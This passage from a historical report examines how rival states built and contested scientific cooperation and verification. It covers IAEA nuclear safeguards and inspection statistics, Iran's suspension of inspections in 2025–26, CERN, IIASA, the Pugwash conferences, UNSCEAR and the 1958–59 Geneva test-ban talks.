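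- The Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb and then fallen out with it. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that a prototype weapon was packed and ready for shipment when Moscow cancelled it, though Fischer warns that he was not always a reliable witness. China tested its own bomb in 1964, and Moscow could expect to be among its targets.
- West Germany was building up a nuclear industry. Fischer believes this was the underlying cause.

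Fischer admits a weakness in the third reason, which is that in 1963 nobody could be sure IAEA inspectors would ever enter West Germany, because Euratom stood in the way. But his explanation fits the later behavior of two Soviet allies, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which offered in 1966 to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities if West Germany did the same. The missile crisis probably explains the timing better than the German question does, since Moscow had worried about Germany for years. Soviet archives might settle this. Fischer's account is an informed inference by an official who knew many of the people involved.

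Whatever the Soviet Union's reasons for supporting safeguards in 1963, the IAEA had done nothing to earn that support. The change fits well with the cynical view that governments back an institution when it suits them.

With Soviet support and no votes against, the Board approved a fuller set of rules, INFCIRC/66, in 1965. It extended the rules in 1966 to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make fuel. In mid-1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

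This growth came partly from the United States, which had been sending its own inspectors to the countries it supplied and now wanted the IAEA to take over. All of these countries except Japan objected, because they knew and liked the American inspectors, and the IAEA's might come from hostile countries. International inspectors suited the Soviet Union better than American ones did.

### Euratom wants to inspect itself

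Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers took on no such duty, and India had earlier objected to a similar inequality. According to Fischer, the Soviet Union regarded keeping watch on West Germany as the treaty's main objective.

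A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the new safeguards rules. Some NATO governments doubted the wisdom of giving a key post to a Hungarian scientist, Bruno Straub, but he ended up running the committee and, according to Fischer, did an outstanding job. American and Soviet delegates both pressed for strict inspection. Countries such as West Germany and Japan resisted, fearing that inspectors would steal industrial secrets while their American and British competitors went uninspected. Japan proposed that the agency check only whether each state's own control system was operating. The superpowers insisted that inspectors make "independent measurements and observations". In return, routine inspections would cover only declared material, at "strategic points" agreed in advance. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/153, in 1971.

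Euratom still wanted to keep its monopoly, so its ministers told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the treaty's safeguards itself, with the IAEA making only spot checks. Euratom was technically competent and had been running a comprehensive system before the IAEA had any. But the Soviet Union would not rely on West Germany's partners alone to vouch for West Germany. Under the agreement signed in 1973, both organisations inspect. Euratom spends more inspector-days in each plant, but the IAEA can still verify independently. Japan demanded and got equivalent terms, on the condition that its national system become as effective and independent as Euratom's.

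This dispute is better evidence than the 1963 vote that origins matter. Self-interest explains why Moscow wanted West Germany inspected, but not why it would not accept capable European inspectors. The Soviet Union had a seat on the IAEA's Board, had helped write its statute and had its own nationals on its staff, and it had none of this in Euratom.

The Soviet Union, however, was relying on inspectors to watch other countries. Neither it nor the United States had to open its own weapons plants, because both were nuclear powers. The two rivals were therefore agreeing on who should inspect third parties, which is easier than agreeing to inspect each other.

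### How inspectors reach a finding

A safeguards finding begins with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors and operators divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where they can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. The accounting then works like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

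If a zone starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40, ships out 35 and ends with 104.8, then 0.2 kilograms is missing. Some gap is normal because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly, so inspectors check whether it is larger than the measurement error. In 1967 the agency tested this method at a plant in West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through the process and less than 0.3 per cent went unaccounted for. That is a good result, but in a plant separating eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be 24 kilograms, and the agency counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb.

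Inspectors cannot measure everything on each visit, so they attach seals to containers and put cameras in storage areas. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, the previous measurement still holds. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If that continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure again.

IAEA inspectors also take samples. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses more than 1,000 samples of nuclear material a year. Inspectors also swab surfaces for dust, in which the agency's clean laboratory can identify particles containing a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of uranium or plutonium. Such traces can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner admits. The agency also uses laboratories in several member states, including the United States and Russia, and does not tell them which country a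 sample came from. If laboratories in rival countries obtain the same result, neither government can easily claim that the other made it up.

Random sampling is the reason the agency can catch a cheat without checking everything. Imagine a store with 100 containers, each supposed to hold 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. The state has secretly replaced the contents of ten of them, which gives it eight kilograms. Inspectors pick 20 at random and measure what is inside. The chance that the first is genuine is 90 in 100. If it is, 89 of the remaining 99 are genuine, so the chance for the second is 89 in 99, and so on. The chance that all 20 are genuine is:

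90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × … × 71/81 ≈ 0.095

So the inspectors find at least one false container about 90 per cent of the time. Checking 40 raises this to more than 99 per cent. The size of the store matters little. With 1,000 containers and 100 false ones, 20 checks still succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The number of false containers matters much more. If only one of 100 containers is false, inspectors who check 20 will find it one time in five. So they start with the amount a cheat would need and work out how many checks would probably reveal a theft of that size.

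This works even if the inspected state is dishonest, provided that the state cannot predict which containers the inspectors will choose, and that the inspectors choose fairly and report what they find. Other governments have to trust the inspectors, and the staff's mixed nationalities and the Board's approval of each inspector help them do so.

### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

The calculation covers only the containers on the list. If a state builds a secret plant, the chance of finding it by sampling the declared stock is zero. Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and then ran an extensive weapons programme, which the world discovered only in 1991, even though IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites.

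According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*, the limits on inspectors may have been a concession needed to win international support for safeguards. After Iraq, governments agreed to accept more intrusive inspections. Each state can sign a supplementary agreement, based on the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for things the state has not declared.

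Since the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA has used satellite images, published research and intelligence from member states to decide where to inspect. The states with the most intelligence to supply are mainly the United States and its allies, which is the basis of the most serious charge of bias. Random sampling gives every container the same chance of selection, but relying on tips means that states whose enemies have good spies are searched more often, even if every inspector is scrupulously fair.

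The IAEA's defence is that a tip only starts an inquiry. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that wanted to overthrow the government in Tehran, revealed the country's secret nuclear work. Wasil and colleagues recount that IAEA inspectors then investigated on site and found Iran in violation of its obligations. Inspections protect the agency's findings against false tips, but they don't solve the problem of countries on which nobody informs.

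### Iran stops cooperating

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China were among those opposed. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, and an Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect in early July.

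Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since the attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November. Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station in Iran since the attacks, most recently in September 2026. By the agency's count, Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not been able to since June 2025.

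They also know almost nothing about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. The agency reports that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that no technical reason prevents access and that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi had told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

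Iran argues that a country under attack cannot host routine inspections. The United States and Israel struck again from 28 February 2026, and Iran cites President Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear facilities. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible blames the victim. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential.

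These complaints are about bombs and leaks, not the agency's measurements. Readers of an accurate inspection report would learn where the enriched uranium is and how much has survived. A government that expects another attack might want to hide this even from honest inspectors. It might also want to hide it because it is building a bomb, and without inspectors outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. The United States and Israel, which did the bombing, are two of the governments with most reason to want the answer. The United States has a lasting seat on the Board that receives the inspectors' reports, while Israel has never joined the NPT.

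Iran says it will resume full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". The IAEA has suggested a gradual return and says its inspectors could start again at short notice.

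## What did CERN and Pugwash achieve between East and West?

The histories of CERN and the Pugwash conferences bear on a narrower question than this report's: whether scientists from hostile states can work together, and who sets the terms when they do. Neither CERN nor Pugwash assessed risks for governments. CERN's physicists study what matter is made of. At Pugwash, scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons, but no government had commissioned their conclusions or promised to consider them.

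### A laboratory that the rivals did not found together

In 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint European laboratory in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the message with the other founding documents. At a meeting in Florence the next year, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, to help European states set up shared research centres. Rabi was not offering American membership, but the United States wanted Western Europe's science to recover, and it could encourage a laboratory for pure physics without giving away any secrets. The Soviet Union had no say in Florence because it did not join UNESCO until 1954.

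Twelve states signed CERN's convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954 (CERN, 2014). Yugoslavia, the only communist state among them, had broken with Moscow in 1948. The founders ruled out any work for military purposes and promised that CERN's results would be "published or otherwise made generally available", according to the treaty text archived by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960).

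CERN's promises to publish its results and do no military work made the laboratory more acceptable to outsiders. Soviet physicists could read about its discoveries without their government joining or paying, and Soviet generals had less reason to fear its work. Outsiders also didn't have to trust CERN very much, because physicists elsewhere with a powerful enough machine could look for any new particle it announced.

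The Soviet Union responded with its own institute. In March 1956, eleven communist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. Each bloc now had an international laboratory whose members were mostly friendly states, and scientists from each laboratory began visiting the other.

The most substantial exchange came in 1967, when CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet atomic energy committee about a new accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The Soviet machine would reach about 70 billion electronvolts, roughly two and a half times the energy of CERN's, and for some years it was the most powerful in the world. CERN had better equipment for extracting and sorting the particles. It supplied some of that equipment, and in return its physicists could run experiments at Serpukhov. Each side could see whether it was getting its share.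 The two institutions stayed separate, and neither gained a vote in running the other's laboratory.

Russia later became more closely involved with CERN, but never as a full member. CERN (2017) lists Russia, the United States and the Dubna institute as observers to its Council, where member states make decisions. It also lists India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars with each other, as associate members. So rivals can belong to CERN at the same time, but they joined after other countries had founded it and its rules had worked for decades.

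After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024, which forced several hundred scientists at Russian institutes to stop working at CERN or find an employer elsewhere. But the Council kept CERN's separate agreement with Dubna. Ukraine objected that the institute stands on Russian soil and depends heavily on Russian money, though its defenders could reply that it belongs to all its member states. Its founding by several governments seems to have helped it keep a link that Russia's national institutes lost. The Council may also simply have wanted to keep some connection with Russia.

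CERN is a poor precedent for a "CERN for AI" that would include both the United States and China. Western European governments founded CERN among themselves, and the superpowers dealt with it from outside.

### An institute with academies for members

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which opened near Vienna in 1972, is a better example of rivals founding something together. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista recounts its origins in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's former national security adviser, announced the plan at the White House in December 1966. Dzhermen Gvishiani, the Soviet prime minister's son-in-law, led the negotiations for the Soviet Union. The negotiators chose subjects such as industrial production, health and the management of natural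 resources, and took care to keep disarmament activists away. The members were academies of science and similar bodies, so governments were not formally represented, although they provided much of the funding.

This arrangement protected the institute only partly. In 1982 the Reagan administration withdrew its support, partly because officials suspected that the Soviets were using IIASA to gain access to Western technology, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership. As with the IPCC, the change was in American policy rather than in the institute. But because members did not have to be governments, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could take over the seat, and American scientists stayed in the institute without their government's support.

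### A manifesto without Soviet signatures

Pugwash began with a public appeal that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories warned that hydrogen bombs put the survival of humanity in doubt, and called on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Nine of them had won Nobel Prizes, and Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death.

Russell was a staunch anti-communist, but he had worked on the text with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, open communist and president of the communist-dominated World Peace Council. Russell wanted signatures from both blocs. He got one from Poland and none from the Soviet Union.

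Russell failed to get a Soviet scientist to sign. In April 1955 he had sent a draft to Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Skobel'tsyn's reply, which the Communist Party's leadership approved, was cautiously friendly, but he asked for a meeting at which they could edit the final version together. Fabian Lüscher, who wrote the chapter on Soviet scientists in the volume by Kraft and Sachse, thinks the fact that this meeting never took place may partly explain why no Soviet scientist signed. Soviet leaders agreed with much of what Russell wanted to say about nuclear weapons, and soon praised his initiative in their newspapers, but they apparently did not want their scientists to sign a text they had not helped write.

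Russell did better with the conference itself, because he asked the Soviets early. In October 1956 he met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, in the Welsh village of Chirk. He told Topchiev that the plan needed distinguished Soviet scientists to succeed, and that participants would pass resolutions only unanimously and leave disputed political questions aside. When Russell asked about the Hungarian uprising, which had begun two days earlier, Topchiev said he could not judge it because he had no Soviet newspapers in Britain and the English ones contradicted each other.

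### Who paid

A few days after the London announcement, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, had offered to pay for the conference if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how Russell's circle turned him down, as it did the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. They preferred New Delhi, where the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was keen to have them. Then the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain, and they went back to Eaton.

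In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met at the lodge. Eaton also paid for all of the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, and part of the third, in Austria, and his staff did much of the work. At the second conference his assistant, Betty Royon, and her colleagues processed nearly 1,000 pages of material, and his office in Cleveland later sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers ran the 1959 conference in Baden, Austria, without him, and it went noticeably worse.

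According to the American scientists on the organising committee, Eaton did not choose the participants or the agenda. But he was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, talked to the press a great deal and let reporters describe the conferences as his. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him as saying that the next one would be in Moscow because the US State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The American members lost patience, and Eugene Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown published a letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which, as Sachse notes, Rabinowitch himself edited. The letter stated that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that he would fund no more of them.

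The committee gave up money it badly needed because of how Eaton looked to Americans. Nobody had to show that he had influenced its conclusions. In the 1960s the national academy of science in each host country usually paid for the conference instead (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). This funding was steadier and perhaps more prestigious, but in communist countries the academies also served as the link between the scientists and the government. At some conferences, then, an arm of a communist state had replaced a rich man who admired Khrushchev, yet this seems to have troubled American opinion less. By then it was well known that the conferences moved between East and West and that the host usually paid.

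### How the organisers tried to create trust

At the end of 1957 a committee of five took charge of Pugwash: Russell and the physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Skobel'tsyn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 they enlarged it to nine, with three members from each of the three countries that then had nuclear weapons. The committee chose the venues, subjects and guests. Rotblat ran Pugwash as secretary general until 1973.

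Participants came as individuals. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The organisers set aside small rooms for private talks and filled the evenings with picnics, concerts and banquets. In a declaration issued in Vienna in 1958, they claimed that scientists of different nations "easily find a common basis of understanding", whatever their politics.

Kraft and Sachse call the belief that Pugwash scientists could put their loyalties aside for a few days a myth, though a useful one. It gave them a reason to come, and to come again when the arguments turned bitter. But participants took up national positions at every meeting, most of all during crises. Some friendships formed across the blocs. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Topchiev, a loyal, longtime Communist Party member.

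### Twelve pages of instructions

Topchiev's delegation at Pugwash in 1957 consisted of three scientists from the Soviet Academy and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was also watching the meeting for the KGB. The party's leaders had approved all four. When they returned, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking advantage of the growing movement among scientists against nuclear tests. The party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a large conference in Moscow, which more than 2,000 scientists and scholars attended that September. By mid-August party officials had also got 198 Soviet scientists to sign a statement that backed a Soviet proposal to halt tests without inspection and cited Pugwash as a step in the right direction.

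The delegates to the second conference carried twelve pages of directives from the Academy's governing body. They were to rally scientists behind a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. Their opening statement was to mention the Soviet satellites launched a few months before, which had shown that Soviet rockets could in theory reach any point on Earth. They were also to maintain that only weapons, not civilian nuclear power, posed a radiation danger.

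Lüscher sees the Soviet participants as people who had to satisfy two loyalties, rather than as puppets. In their reports to Moscow, they stressed how far Western scientists agreed with Soviet policy, which helped persuade the party to keep sending them. Topchiev would report fierce political arguments, to show that he had conceded nothing, and then add that scientists could find a common language.

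The organisers in London knew how close the Soviet members were to power and regarded it as an asset. Evangelista calls this a paradox of state strength. In the Soviet system a few people made the decisions, so a scientist they trusted could carry an idea to the top, although he could not criticise his government in public. American and British scientists could criticise theirs freely, but often nobody in office would listen. Soviet delegates with the same independence would have been more pleasant to talk to, but the talks would probably have been less useful.

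### Was it a front?

Many in the West suspected Pugwash of being a communist front, a body that poses as independent while a communist party directs it. The suspicion had some basis, since Joliot-Curie also presided over the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which campaigned against American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones, and Powell was a leading member. Soviet propaganda used the word "peace" so often that the Pugwash leaders were wary of using it. Russell insisted on keeping the conferences separate from the federation, and Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped organise the first one, stepped back in case his politics harmed Pugwash.

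Evidence from Soviet archives counts against the charge that Moscow controlled Pugwash. Evangelista found that in the early years the Soviet Foreign Ministry much preferred organisations that were more clearly friendly to communism. Khrushchev overruled it after corresponding with the Hungarian-American physicist Leo Szilard, who argued for Pugwash and for direct contacts between American and Soviet scientists. If Moscow had controlled Pugwash, its diplomats would hardly have complained that other organisations served them better. The Soviet government controlled its own delegation and exploited the results, but that is much less than running the organisation.

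Paul Rubinson's chapter on the American side, in the same volume, shows that suspicion harmed Pugwash even without proof. Foundations that feared being associated with it gave their money to safer causes. President Kennedy had sent the conferences official greetings as a polite, minor endorsement, but in 1964 Bundy, then still in the White House, declined to have Johnson send any. Senior American participants took this as a warning. The physicist Bernard Feld wrote to Rabinowitch that at the next conference, in Venice, he had defended the "establishment" position more than he normally would have because he felt that people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. The American government could thus influence what its scientists said without giving them twelve pages of directives.

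Both governments also came to find the conferences useful. After the Moscow conference of 1960, Western governments increasingly sent people close to power, including Henry Kissinger, who advised the US government while at Harvard, and Solly Zuckerman, a senior scientific adviser to the British government. This made Pugwash a better channel between governments but perhaps also made it less independent.

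### China comes, leaves and returns

Russell and Joliot-Curie wrote to the Chinese geologist Li Siguang about the manifesto, believing they were approaching a colleague. Their letters reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. Officials drafted replies in Li's name over several months, but Russell never received one.

China sent the theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan to the 1957 Pugwash conference and to three more, the last in Moscow in 1960, and then stopped taking part. Barrett (2022), in *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, calls 1960 a turning point in Chinese scientific diplomacy and attributes it to changes abroad and in China's own politics. China's break with Moscow was under way. China was also building a nuclear bomb that it would need to test, while Pugwash was discussing how to stop such tests.

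Pugwash's make-up may also have mattered. A Chinese scientist attended the founding meeting, but the committee that ran Pugwash afterwards had nine members from the three nuclear powers and none from China. That cannot explain when China left, because the committee had been this way since 1958 and Zhou kept attending for two more years. But without a seat, China had little to lose by leaving. When the committee opened to other countries in 1962, with one seat for India or Japan, China had already left.

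Before China formally returned to Pugwash in 1985, Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin kept up informal contacts, which Gordon Barrett traces in *Minding the Gap* (2020). Evangelista reports Barrett's view that Pugwash helped to avoid or settle conflicts involving China even while China stayed away. That is a large claim for a few friendships, and it is hard to check because a conflict that never happened leaves no record of why. According to a review, Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* presents scientists like Zhou mainly as emissaries of the state, although their meetings abroad did include genuine scientific exchange.

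### Did governments act on what Pugwash discussed?

In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear weapons, but the evidence that they changed policy is weaker than the honour suggests. Participants wrote much of the early history themselves. They also communicated by telephone and in person to protect confidences, and many government records remain secret.

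Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on a policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. In their later book, Kraft and Sachse prefer to move away from the question of influence, and suggest that the organisation's long life is itself a sign that it was useful. This argument seems weak, because organisations can survive for decades on the loyalty of their members. Evangelista, who credits Pugwash in his own work with helping to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, complains in his commentary that many of the book's chapters have curiously little on whether the conferences affected war and peace.

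One proposal allows a closer look. By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating for years over a ban on nuclear tests, and the hardest problem was underground tests, because a small one shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. Seismic stations record two kinds of wave, one travelling at about 8 kilometres a second and a slower one at about 4.5. The gap between their arrivals gives the distance:

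distance = delay ÷ (1/4.5 − 1/8)

A delay of 50 seconds means that the source is a little over 500 kilometres away. Records from three stations are enough to locate it. But weak waves fade before they reach distant stations, so the Americans wanted instruments inside the Soviet Union to detect small tests, and inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its earlier offer of inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* reports that it said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Stations with Soviet staff would not have satisfied Washington either.

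At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way round this. Unstaffed automatic stations would stand on the nuclear powers' territory. An international body would provide the instruments in sealed containers, collect them at intervals, check the seals and read the records. The Soviets would not have foreigners living beside the instruments, and the Americans would not depend on Soviet operators. A host that faked a record would also have to make it match the records from stations in other countries. Only the nearby station would detect the smallest tests, so for those the seal would be the only safeguard against faking.

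Scientists from both sides had signed a proposal for such stations in September, and that December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of them on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. This is about as close as Pugwash came to direct influence, and the Soviet participants' access to their leaders makes it plausible that the proposal influenced the offer.

Pugwash's influence on the Soviet offer is uncertain. An American government panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959, before the London conference, and the Cuban missile crisis, which probably also helped to turn Moscow towards safeguards, fell between the conference and the offer. Pugwash may have mattered mostly because Soviet scientists endorsed the idea there. Khrushchev could accept a proposal his own academicians had helped to write more easily than one from an American panel. In 1955 Moscow had held back from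 a text it could not edit, but its scientists had co-written this one. Documents showing how Khrushchev viewed the proposal's origin may exist, but the sequence of events alone cannot show whether it influenced him.

The stations were never built, because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany them. *Towards a Test Ban*, published in The Harvard Crimson in March 1963, reported that American negotiators had lowered their demand from 10–12 inspections a year to seven, while the Soviets would not accept more than three. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) adds that factions at home kept both leaders from compromising further. The partial ban of August 1963 did not cover underground tests, which the sealed boxes were meant to detect.

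## Can rivals jointly assess a technology that both use for weapons?

Four years before Pugwash scientists proposed sealed stations to detect secret nuclear tests, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva, on their governments' orders, to study how to detect such tests. Their conference was one of three joint assessments of nuclear testing that the superpowers took part in while both were still testing. The others were a UN committee on radiation, founded in 1955 and still active, and a group of seismologists that first met in 1976 and designed most of today's test-ban monitoring system. Both superpowers joined all three at or near the start, so a rival's late arrival cannot explain why the Geneva effort collapsed and the others survived.

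### Counting fallout at the UN

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. The US Atomic Energy Commission was badly placed to reassure people about fallout because it made the American bombs. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the commission then published a report on fallout, which critics attacked as a biased justification of testing.

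In December 1955 the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to receive and publish governments' reports on radiation and its hazards. India had been calling for a halt to nuclear tests since 1954, and the committee suited the American government because it offered a response to public alarm that didn't require giving up any tests. The American representative, Shields Warren, had previously run the Atomic Energy Commission's division of biology and medicine.

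Fifteen states had seats. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing weapons. Czechoslovakia was the only member from the communist bloc besides the Soviet Union. The rest were Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico and Sweden.

The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, studied a militarily sensitive subject. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) traces the world's radioactivity-monitoring networks to the military surveillance that the superpowers began in the late 1940s. An intelligence service can use the same filter that catches radioactive dust for a health study to detect that a rival has exploded a nuclear bomb.

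The committee held its first full session in March 1956, according to the IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, and reported in 1958, when all three nuclear powers were testing heavily. Soviet members wanted the report to call for an immediate end to tests. The majority thought this was outside a scientific committee's competence, but agreed to state that ending the contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health. Both sides could accept this wording because Moscow could quote it and it placed no obligation on Washington.

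According to the IAEA, a speaker at the committee's fiftieth anniversary credited its early reports with laying the scientific foundation for the treaties against atmospheric testing. The claim has some basis, though it was meant as praise for an anniversary. Richards and Zavales describe how measurements of rising fallout in the spring of 1962, and fears about radioactive iodine in milk, strengthened American support for banning atmospheric tests.

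UNSCEAR probably lasted because it asked little of its members. Fallout comes down everywhere, so any government with a laboratory could compare the committee's figures with its own. The committee also left safety standards to other bodies, including the IAEA, and never had to decide whether a member was cheating.

### An agreement based on one explosion

The scientists who met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 had to consider cheating. Since 1946 the United States had insisted on working controls before any arms agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. When American officials proposed that scientists work out the controls, Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev gave way.

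Richards and Zavales point out that the two governments read this sentence differently. Soviet officials thought that a treaty was coming and that the experts would settle its details. The Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent only three junior observers. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American scientists included an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman, James Fisk, whom officials considered neutral. No neutral country took part. Eight countries sent experts, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account published by the CIA, describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

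Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, because they produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. For underground tests, the experts had measurements of only one fully contained nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. Western experts noticed that a country hosting a station could disguise an explosion as an earthquake by switching a few wires so that upward movement was recorded as downward, so they refused to rely on stations that the suspected country ran by itself.

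Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested a network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He thought this network could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides recommended the network in August and declared a "workable and effective" control system technically feasible.

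Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify, but the experts left open the large question of how to decide on each visit. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The West wanted every one to trigger a visit. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### Two lines through the same data

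In October 1958 the United States conducted more underground tests in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told Tsarapkin that, based on the new data, Penney's network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, whereas the conference had estimated 20 to 100.

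At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb and a leading opponent of a test ban, physicists at the RAND Corporation had worked out how to muffle a nuclear test. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of being crushed, which could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Barth notes that the network could then miss an explosion twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

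Time reported that the Soviets refused for months to listen to the new evidence. When their experts returned to Geneva in November 1959, they argued that the American data did not count because the seismographs were not the model specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, Soviet ones included, met the specification. Fedorov said that the 1958 report, unlike the Bible, could be interpreted in only one way.

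The two delegations also fitted different formulas to the same underground explosions. M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas give magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07 for a 20-kiloton explosion, which are nearly the same, but 3.65 and 4.2 for a one-kiloton explosion. This gap mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. The Americans expected about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide above the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

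Much of the dispute was about which readings to include. The structure of the Earth's mantle spreads out and weakens seismic waves in a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. Soviet seismologists left out readings from this zone because those readings made explosions look smaller than they were. Romney insisted on using all the data. Both choices were defensible, and each supported the policy of the scientists' own government.

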